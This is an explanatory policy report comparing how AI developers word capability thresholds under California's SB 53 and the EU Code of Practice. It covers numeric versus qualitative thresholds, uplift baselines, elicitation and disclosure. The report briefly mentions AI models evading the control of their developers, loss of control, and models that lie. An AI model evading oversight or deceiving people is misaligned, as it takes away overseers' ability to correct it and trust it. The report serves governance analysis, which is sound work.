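# Qualitative and Numeric Capability Thresholds in Legally Required AI Safety Frameworks

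## What capability thresholds are and which documents state them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents on how they test those models for severe risks and reduce the risks they find. Companies call these documents safety policies, scaling policies or governance frameworks, among other names, and this report calls them all frameworks. They address very large-scale harm from biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that their developers can no longer control. California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework since January 1, 2026. The European Union expects a similar document from companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act.

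Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could help cyberattackers enough to cause additional severe harm. For a model that reaches it, Google recommends a security standard meant to stop insiders and well-funded criminal groups from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google also releases such a model to outside users only after an internal body has reviewed the remaining risk and found it acceptable.

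Much therefore depends on whether the model is above or below the threshold, and the developer normally determines this itself. Whether a regulator, a researcher or a member of the public could also determine it, and prove it, depends first of all on how the developer has written the threshold.

### From voluntary promise to legal duty

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development of a model.

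At that stage a company could weaken or ignore its policy without breaking any law specific to such policies. The EU moved first, publishing its Code in July 2025. Companies may decline to sign the Code, but the AI Act binds them either way. *AISN 59 EU Publishes General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explains that companies benefit from signing because regulators will assume that a company following the Code also complies with the Act. California directly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework.

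Lawmakers in both places adopted a structure that companies already used. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, compares US state bills and shows how common this was. The most demanding bills stalled, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and noted that it would formalize what Anthropic and many of its competitors were already doing. Each developer therefore still writes its own thresholds, as it did when the frameworks were voluntary, and the state can hold it only to those thresholds.

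### Uplift, baseline, indicator, elicitation

Four terms from the testing of models recur in nearly every framework.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. If 10 of 50 beginners complete a practice task using a search engine, and 25 of another 50 complete it using the model, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

The *baseline* is the set of tools that people are assumed to have without the model; for those beginners, it is the search engine. Developers choose very different baselines. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses whatever is available now, including open-weights models, which anyone can download. The same new model could therefore show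 a large uplift over the tools of 2021 but hardly any over a recent open-weights model.

An *indicator* is a test score used as a proxy for a capability or risk that nobody can measure directly. A company cannot, for instance, have someone build a weapon to find out whether its model would help. Microsoft first tests general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, which it regards as precursors of dangerous ones. If a model scores high, staff examine it more closely.

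*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking exercise when a tester only asks it to try may succeed once the tester gives it software tools and better instructions. Microsoft lists extra training on the task and teams of cooperating models among its methods. OpenAI treats the ability it finds in any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, since users may later get more out of the model than its testers did. Readers therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or was poorly tested.

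### One threshold, written three ways

In an invented example, a developer worried about hacking by beginners could set its threshold at the point where the model gives a novice meaningful help in breaking into an ordinary company's network. This is a *qualitative threshold*, a level stated in words that someone must judge. Here, they must decide how much help is meaningful, who counts as a novice, and which networks are ordinary.

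The developer could instead define the threshold as solving at least 60 of the 100 exercises in NetTest, a set of simulated break-ins. That is a *numeric threshold*, a value on a named measurement. Or it could keep the sentence about the novice as the threshold and add that a NetTest score of 60 or more counts as evidence that the model may have reached it. This is a *mixed threshold*, in which people judge whether the model meets a written description and use the score to inform that judgment.

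If the model now scores 63, it has crossed the numeric threshold, and an outside researcher could show this by repeating the test. The researcher would need the exercises, a comparable level of elicitation and the right version of the model, which is often one the public never sees. According to its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, Meta typically assesses a model before adding its safety measures. A researcher who had NetTest but only the public version of the model, which refuses many hacking requests, might get a score of 20 and learn little about the model's capabilities.

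A score of 63 does not determine whether the model crosses the qualitative threshold. The developer's experts may find the score alarming, or they may say that the exercises are much easier than real networks. Under the mixed threshold, they must investigate. They might give the model to 40 novices, see that only three break in, and conclude that the help falls short of "meaningful". A researcher who reproduced the score would have shown that the investigation was required, but the developer could agree and still report that its model was below the threshold.

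Anyone can verify whether a model has crossed the numeric threshold, but that threshold can miss a real danger. If NetTest leaves out the trick emails through which many real break-ins begin, a model could score 45, stay below the threshold, and still greatly help a novice. Microsoft gives a similar reason for keeping qualitative thresholds, which it says offer "important flexibility" while the science of risk assessment is young. That flexibility leaves someone who works for the company to decide how to apply the threshold.

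### The documents developers use

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that some of the new texts lack quantitative thresholds. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, set two numeric conditions for releasing a model in its framework of December 30, 2025, which it declared compliant with SB 53 (xAI, 2025). Six months later it replaced that framework with one that uses the terms of the EU Code and contains neither number (xAI, 2026). Both numbers were *safeguard thresholds*, limits on how a model behaves (how often it answers forbidden questions, how often it lies), so even the earlier framework did not state how capable a model would have to be before xAI called it dangerous.

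Amazon has changed its framework the least. It published the *Frontier Model Safety Framework* around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, months before the EU finished its Code. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues) still applied it to a new model in January 2026.

The table gives the latest known public version of each document as of December 2026.

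| Developer | Document | First and latest versions | Relation to SB 53 and the EU Code | Public in full? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025; by July 2026 it also covered harmful manipulation | Named as the framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" | Yes |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Named as the SB 53 framework; a summary of a separate EU document | Yes for California; summary only for the EU |
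| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024; version 3.1, April 2026 | No separate compliance framework | Yes |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, formerly Frontier AI Framework | Version 2, 2026 | Introduction names neither; Meta refused to sign the Code | Yes |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 2025 version replaced in June 2026 | Earlier version names SB 53; current one uses the Code's terms | Yes |
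| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025; revised February 2026 | Names SB 53, the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025; no later version known | Predates both | Yes |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the legal document for California, but for the EU it is only the public summary of a longer text that OpenAI calls its Safety & Security Framework. A European reader who wants to compare a model with OpenAI's thresholds therefore has to use the summary, without any further detail the longer text may contain.

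Meta refused to sign the Code and called it overreach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). In July 2026 it signed a different EU code, on AI-generated content, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*. The AI Act still applies to Meta, but the company has not accepted the Code's specific measures, including those on thresholds.

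### Two documents at one company

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep an older, voluntary policy alongside the *compliance framework*, the document they name as meeting their legal duty. Anthropic's voluntary policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both companies give much the same reason for having two documents. The law sets a minimum, and they also want to state what they think developers ought to do, which may go further or simply differ. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the voluntary policy as a statement of what best practices should be as the technology changes. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says its compliance framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

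OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The compliance framework follows California's much lower figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Although this definition changed the document's scope, it did not lower the capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which OpenAI copied from the voluntary policy almost word for word.

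*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes Google DeepMind's apparent decision not to have a separate compliance framework and repeats an earlier argument that the separation was unnecessary. A single document is easier for outsiders to use, because they don't have to work out which of two texts a promise belongs to. But it also exposes everything in it to legal scrutiny, and a cautious legal department may respond by removing the more ambitious promises.

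SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its published frontier AI framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each said which of their documents is that framework. Breaking a promise in the compliance framework can violate the law, while breaking one made only in the voluntary policy is a matter of reputation. The companies also accept different duties when they revise the two documents. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its compliance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

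OpenAI's compliance framework and its voluntary Preparedness Framework are less separate than their titles suggest. SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how they manage them, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. A false claim about a voluntary policy might therefore break the law even where departing from the policy would not. OpenAI's compliance framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how the company decides to release models. An enforcer could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the legal document, but OpenAI could answer that it offered the appendix only as "additional detail".

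SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, even with the enforceable document. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, predicts that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Some of the arrangements that would help an outsider most are in the voluntary documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains why it considers its models safe enough to keep developing and deploying. Unless Anthropic's compliance framework contains the same commitment, the company could drop that review without breaching its SB 53 duty to follow the framework.

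## What SB 53 and the EU Code require a threshold to be

California's SB 53 and the EU Code both leave developers to write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 covers these thresholds in one clause. The Code sets more conditions, including that thresholds be "measurable", a word that clause does not use.

### The California clause, phrase by phrase

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, the second of which is "defining and assessing thresholds". A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computing power, and that took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

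SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach, largely regardless of the approach's quality. A company could write that a panel of its own biologists decides, by discussion, when a model has become dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) read the nearly final bill similarly. It found no "particular standards for these disclosures" and concluded that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Taken literally, "whether" would let a company report that it has no thresholds, but the statute is a little stricter because it requires a framework to cover "all of the following", including thresholds.

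SB 53 refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". No agency sets or approves them, so two companies can choose very different levels and both comply.

The thresholds are meant to establish "whether a frontier model has capabilities" of a dangerous kind, so they have to concern what a model can do. This is the only real constraint on their content. xAI's framework of December 2025 fits it badly, because both of its numbers were safeguard thresholds rather than capability thresholds. xAI could reply that the law asked it only to describe its approach.

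The relevant capabilities are those that "could pose a catastrophic risk". "Could" is a low and unclear standard, because almost any strong model could contribute to a disaster in some imaginable case. The clause also allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", so a company may set one level or several.

A lawyer arguing for a stricter reading of the clause would start with the Legislature's findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and with the instruction to interpret the act liberally. California's attorney general might use these to argue that a phrase nobody can apply is not a threshold. That argument has some merit against an empty phrase, but it can't justify requiring numbers. The bill's history also weighs against a stricter reading. The Assembly committee's list of changes that narrowed the bill includes dropping the independent audits that would have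 been required from 2030 and merging a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk.

How detailed a framework must be is still an open question. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists it among the choices that California makes at the start of implementation. California may also set baseline safety standards itself. In November 2026 it published recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", do so, according to the Governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those are only recommendations, and for now the developer's own wording is the standard.

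### Fifty people and a billion dollars

SB 53 does use numbers to define the harm. The Legislature defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

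- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's figures measure harm in the world, so a developer needs assumptions that the statute does not supply to turn them into a threshold for a model's capabilities. Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill more than 50 people, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 1%. A model that doubles every group's chances raises this to about 2%. If only ten groups try, the same model, with the same test scores, raises the yearly chance from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. SB 53 gives no probability at which a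 risk becomes "material", so someone must judge whether either increase qualifies.

OpenAI's two documents define severe harm very differently but use almost the same biological and chemical thresholds, so the connection between the definition of harm and the threshold is loose in practice. To make those thresholds numeric, OpenAI would have to choose a test and decide what score corresponds to an unacceptable chance of 50 deaths.

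Under the definition, a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, this excludes the invented threshold for a model that gives a novice hacker meaningful help, because a person directs that attack. A company may still include such a threshold, but it must then follow it, because SB 53 holds developers to their published frameworks.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (foundation models are broadly trained, general-purpose AI models). This works as a partial baseline, because a company can discount information its model provides if a textbook also contains it, but not merely because a rival's chatbot also provides it. Microsoft's baseline is more generous to the developer on this point because it includes open-weights models. SB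 53's exclusion covers only information, so the statute sets no baseline for a model that helps a beginner work out why an experiment failed, which a textbook can't do.

### Risk tiers in the EU Code

The European counterpart is Measure 4.1 in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), produced by working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The Code uses *systemic risk* to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A company that has signed the Code must define *risk tiers* for each systemic risk it identifies. These are levels of risk defined in terms of model capabilities, and they may also incorporate a model's behavioural tendencies, estimates of risk or "other suitable metrics". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

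That last condition means that when a model reaches the top tier, the company has to write a higher one. In its framework, the company must also outline the safeguards each tier will require and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far.

The company has to finalize its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, so the tiers are set before release but not necessarily before testing. A company that dislikes an early test result could still change the tier, although it would have to record how and why in a changelog and give the new text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

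The Code allows other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but it requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The cyber category is wider than California's because it includes making attacks much easier for malicious people. Harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale distortion of what people believe or do, has no equivalent among SB 53's three kinds of conduct. Signatories must write measurable tiers for it even though it may be the hardest of the four to measure.

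The Code requires a signatory to leave a safety margin when it applies its tiers, but does not fix the margin's size. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, abilities the model may gain after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. The signatory may proceed with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule. It requires a developer to describe how it applies safeguards, and the developer has a duty to stop only if it has written one into its framework.

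### What "measurable" can mean

The Code's glossary does not define "measurable", although it defines other general terms such as "appropriate" and "including". On a numeric reading, a tier is measurable only if it is a value on a scale, such as completing 60 of the 100 exercises in NetTest, the invented set of simulated break-ins. On an evidential reading, a tier can be any condition that evidence could settle. For example, a supervised trial could show that "the model can break into a fully patched company network without human help" is true, even though the statement contains no score.

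Ordinary usage favours the numeric reading of "measurable", since people usually measure things in units. The safety margin favours it too, because a margin is easiest to picture as a distance on a scale. The wording of Measure 3.4, under which signatories estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, also favours it. That measure explicitly accepts estimates that are "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples. The drafters could have allowed qualitative answers for tiers in the same way, but they wrote "measurable" instead.

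But Measure 3.4 also provides the best argument for the evidential reading. A tier may incorporate risk estimates, and those estimates may be expressed in words. A tier that depends partly on whether a risk is "critical" can't be purely numeric, yet under the Code it should still be measurable. The Code also states explicitly when scores must be compared. A company can skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, but only if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor, harmless gains. Measure 4.1 has no such condition. A company can also leave a margin without using a scale, for instance by treating a model that comes close to a tier as having reached it.

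The evidential reading fits the text better, and it is stricter than it may sound. Suppose a company sets its threshold at "meaningful help", and three of 40 novices break into the network with the model's assistance. If the company has never explained how much help is meaningful, its experts can call this result meaningful or not, and no further trial will settle the matter. If it has explained that ten successes would be enough, it has more or less written a numeric threshold. "Meaningful help" without an explanation therefore fails on both readings. The two readings differ on yes-or-no conditions, such as the unaided break-in, which only the evidential reading allows.

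Using test scores to inform the verdict on a mixed threshold makes the indicator measurable, but does not by itself make the tier measurable. A developer would have a better defence if it argued that trained experts can themselves act as a measuring instrument, as examiners do when they grade essays. This works if separate panels reach the same verdict from the same evidence. The Code's glossary gives the argument some support, since it mentions agreement between human annotators as one sign of a sound evaluation. A company using this defence would need to show such agreement, ideally with some outside experts on the panels.

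The glossary leaves the AI Office to choose between the readings, either in guidance or when it assesses a company's framework. Signatories accept that the chapter must be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and in accordance with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act. The purpose does not obviously favour numbers, because a precise score on a poor test would satisfy the numeric reading but might do little to reduce risk.

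### What the public gets and what only a regulator gets

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, including thresholds | Public, with redactions that the developer must explain | Full text to the AI Office; a public summary if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Risk assessment of a released model | Public summary of the assessment and its results | Detailed report to the AI Office; a public summary on the same condition |
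| Risk assessment of internal use | Confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | No separate report; the detailed report falls due when the company markets the model |

California makes more of the rules public, but the EU Code gives the regulator far more of the evidence. For each model, the Code requires a report with all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and an explanation of how the testers ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company must also justify why it considers the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. With this report, an official could do much of the work of checking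 whether a model had passed a tier. The public may get only "high-level descriptions", and only where publication is necessary under the Code.

Under SB 53, neither the public nor the state routinely receives the tests. A developer must summarise the results of its assessments when it releases a model, but the statute doesn't explicitly require it to give scores or name the threshold the model reached. The developer may also redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could in principle publish a verbal threshold and redact the score that triggers a closer look. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

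Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to track. The Assembly committee notes that amendments removed assessments of these models from the public disclosures. The state now receives summaries instead, which SB 53 exempts from California's public records law. A model could therefore cross a threshold during internal use months before its release, and nobody outside the company and the state would have a right to know.

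### The law's own number: 10^26 operations

SB 53 sets one numeric threshold for models. It covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that computers perform during training. The statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model learns from feedback on its answers. The threshold determines which models the law covers, not which ones count as dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such numbers this way, to select models for scrutiny, and then using evaluations to inform the choice of safeguards.

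When SB 53 passed, observers expected it to cover more models over time. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), noted that more models could cross the compute threshold as computing improved and investment continued. At Anthropic, better training methods have counteracted this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training, and so does Kaplan's figure, according to a Twitter clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

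Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53. The statute did not require Anthropic to apply its framework to them, publish transparency reports for them, or report critical safety incidents involving them. The Legislature encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53, because "most" allows for some larger models and a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training even one. Anthropic treats itself as covered and has identified the framework it uses to comply. It can also commit to applying that framework to every model it makes, and this commitment might be enforceable even for the smaller models, because SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. Anthropic could object that the statute requires a framework only for frontier models, so a court might have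 to decide. The whistleblower provisions reach further because they define catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size.

A model below SB 53's compute threshold may still be unsafe, and EU rules may still apply to it. The AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside SB 53 but could still need risk tiers under the Code if it advanced the frontier.

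The episode also shows that a clear numeric threshold is of little use to outsiders when only the company knows how much computing power it used. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the legal threshold. In a comment under backslashN's post, he now estimates that several of them fall below it. Anyone who had relied on his earlier estimate would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic owed transparency reports for those models. Even someone with the company's records would not always know what to count. For example, SB 53 does not specify whether the total for a small model trained on a larger model's answers includes the computing power behind the larger model.

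SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. SB 53 has no similar requirement for the thresholds that developers write themselves.

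## Thresholds stated in words

Developers state most of their thresholds in words. A typical threshold describes a model that gives a certain kind of attacker a certain amount of help in causing severe harm. Companies differ in how precisely they specify the attacker, the help and the harm, and an outsider can hold a company only to what it has specified.

### Taking a threshold apart

OpenAI puts a model in Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what they would have had with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A tester therefore knows whom to recruit, what to give the control group and what the novices have to achieve. The tier's definition doesn't specify how much help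 is meaningful. It also doesn't specify how deadly the threat has to be, although the framework's general definition of severe harm gives some guidance on that.

The table breaks down thresholds from six companies in the same way. It gives Anthropic's thresholds as the company restated them in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the tests it ran before releasing the model in September. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table uses the September 2025 wording of the cyber level, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues reproduce in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Meta's and Microsoft's wordings also date from 2025, and both companies have since revised their frameworks.

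| Threshold | Who gets help | How much | Baseline | Towards what | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant background | "meaningful" | Tools of 2021 | Creating a known threat | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cyber, Tier 2 | Small organizations | "substantial" | Not stated | Removing bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks | Not stated |
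| Anthropic, biological and chemical, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | "significantly" | Not stated | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | "catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, cyber, Tier 2 | Nobody: the model acts alone | All of the work | Not stated | Whole operations, with novel methods | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | "sufficient" | A world without generative AI | High-impact cyberattacks | "severe" |
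| Meta, highest level (2025) | Depends on the scenario | "uniquely enable" | Implied: every other tool | Carrying out a listed threat scenario | Catastrophic |
| Microsoft, weapons (2025) | Any actor | "significant" | Today's tools, including open-weights models | Developing and using a weapon | Not stated |
| Amazon, weapons | Non-experts | "material" | Other public research and tools | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon | Not stated |

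Small differences in wording between these cells can decide whether a model meets a threshold. Anthropic gives undergraduate science and engineering degrees as its example of a basic technical background, so a physics graduate has one, but that background may not be *relevant* in OpenAI's sense. A model that helps people make a toxin but not spread it could meet OpenAI's threshold, which ends with creating the threat, but not Anthropic's or Amazon's, which include deploying it.

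OpenAI's compliance framework adds conditions to the cyber threshold in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. In the voluntary version, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, a model reached the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Under the compliance framework, the model must provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing those bottlenecks. Testers can use the added wording to decide whom to recruit. But OpenAI can now also find a model below the threshold because the uplift was not substantial or because the organizations it helped were not small.

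### How much is "meaningful"?

Most of these companies describe the amount of help with an adjective or adverb, and none of those words specifies an exact amount. Anthropic uses two of them for the same threshold in the same document. In the summary of its system card, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. In the full definition, it must "significantly help" such people make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. Anthropic presumably intends no difference between the two words, but a lawyer who had to prove that a model had passed CB-1 would want to know which one applied.

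Google DeepMind's "sufficient" differs in that it means enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Anyone who knew what Google counts as severe and could calculate the expected harm could work out how much help was enough, though the calculation would be difficult.

Another approach is to describe each step of a scale. Anthropic asks outside and internal specialists to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and then rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Even with these descriptions, the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed widely. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), and another gave it a 0. They rated different scenarios, so they weren't judging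 identical evidence, but the spread still makes it harder for a developer to argue that "significant" is measurable because trained experts agree about it.

Anthropic defines CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, by a comparison rather than an adjective. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. This means that a well-resourced team using the model could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The threshold is still qualitative, but testers know what to compare.

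Anthropic ran a comparison of roughly this kind. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, but it placed the model below CB-2, partly because of the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. The definition allows this verdict, because matching a specialist in plant disease falls short of replacing a world-leading designer of weapons. The exercise still shows that Anthropic's definition gives more guidance than the word "significantly", because an outsider who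 accepted the definition would at least know what experiment to run next.

OpenAI makes stronger claims for its own wording, calling its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", the EU Code's term, and writing that its system for weapons "quantifies model capabilities". Neither set of tiers contains a number. Parts of the cyber Tier 3 come close to being measurable, if the term covers any condition that evidence could settle. A model with software tools can reach that tier by developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Testers could show that a model had done this in three systems, but they would have to ask OpenAI whether three counts as "many". The weapons tier refers to "meaningful" assistance, which gives testers no comparable events to count.

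Some of the examples OpenAI gives for its tiers overlap. For weapons, Tier 1 includes a model that troubleshoots common failures without prompting and gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. Tier 2 includes one whose detailed information "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". An outsider with a transcript of a model correctly fixing a failed experiment could justify either tier, even though only Tier 2 help counts as more than minor.

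### One result, three baselines

The choice of baseline can matter more than the adjective. Suppose testers give volunteers a practice task that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. With the tools of 2021, 10% succeed. With the tools anyone can get today, including other companies' chatbots and open-weights models, 30% succeed. With the new model, 40% succeed. Success with the new model is 4 times as likely as with the 2021 tools, but only about 1.3 times as likely as with today's tools. The uplift is 30 percentage points over the 2021 baseline and 10 over today's.

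OpenAI has to use the first comparison. It would struggle to argue that a fourfold increase is not meaningful, but it could say that the practice task is much easier than creating a real threat, so the model doesn't yet "enable" anyone to create one.

Chatbots were not in wide use until late 2022, so the 2021 figure is a reasonable proxy for Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI, and the uplift is again about fourfold. But Google's threshold also depends on the resulting harm, which the trial doesn't measure. To judge whether the uplift was "sufficient", Google's staff would have to estimate how many groups attempt such an attack.

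Microsoft measures uplift against today's tools, which gives 10 percentage points. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is "significant". If a rival had released an open-weights model the week before that took volunteers to 38%, the uplift would be 2 points, and Microsoft could easily conclude that it was not significant, even though its own model would be just as capable.

Meta's 2025 wording is stricter still. Its highest level applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this excludes the model in the trial, because 30% of people succeed without it. Even a model with which everyone succeeded would not qualify if a competitor's model did the same. Meta also had a lower level, for models that provide "significant uplift", at which it would withhold the model from release, so the uniqueness test mainly decided whether Meta would also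 stop development.

A good argument for using today's tools as the baseline is that a company deciding whether to release this model wants to know what the release would change. Withholding the model would deny attackers only the last 10 points of uplift. Using the 2021 baseline also attributes to the model 20 points that people can already get elsewhere.

A baseline that is updated with each new model can miss a gradual rise in capability. If each of five successive models adds 10 points, and each becomes part of the baseline for the next, success rises from 30% to 80% without any model showing an uplift of more than 10 points. Every company could truthfully report that its release had made little difference. A fixed baseline would detect this rise, but it becomes less useful over time. Today's tools already triple the 2021 success rate, so before long every competent model will be past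 the threshold, and it will no longer distinguish the exceptional ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of leading developers, raises the same problem for cyber thresholds, since a capability that is advanced today may soon be commonplace.

Neither baseline is easy for an outsider to use. A trial against today's tools is simple to set up, but its result may be out of date within months. A trial against the tools of 2021 stays comparable from year to year, but only if someone can keep AI-generated answers away from volunteers searching the web in 2026. An outsider is in the worst position when the company names no baseline, as with OpenAI's cyber tiers. OpenAI's phrase "existing bottlenecks" implies a baseline without giving its date. Once one model has removed a bottleneck, a later model with the same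 ability no longer removes an existing one.

### What a model can do and what harm follows

Anterola and colleagues divide the companies' cyber thresholds into two types. OpenAI's are capability-based, so a model meets them if it can do certain things. Google DeepMind's is outcome-based, so a model meets it if enough additional harm would follow. They point out that the same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

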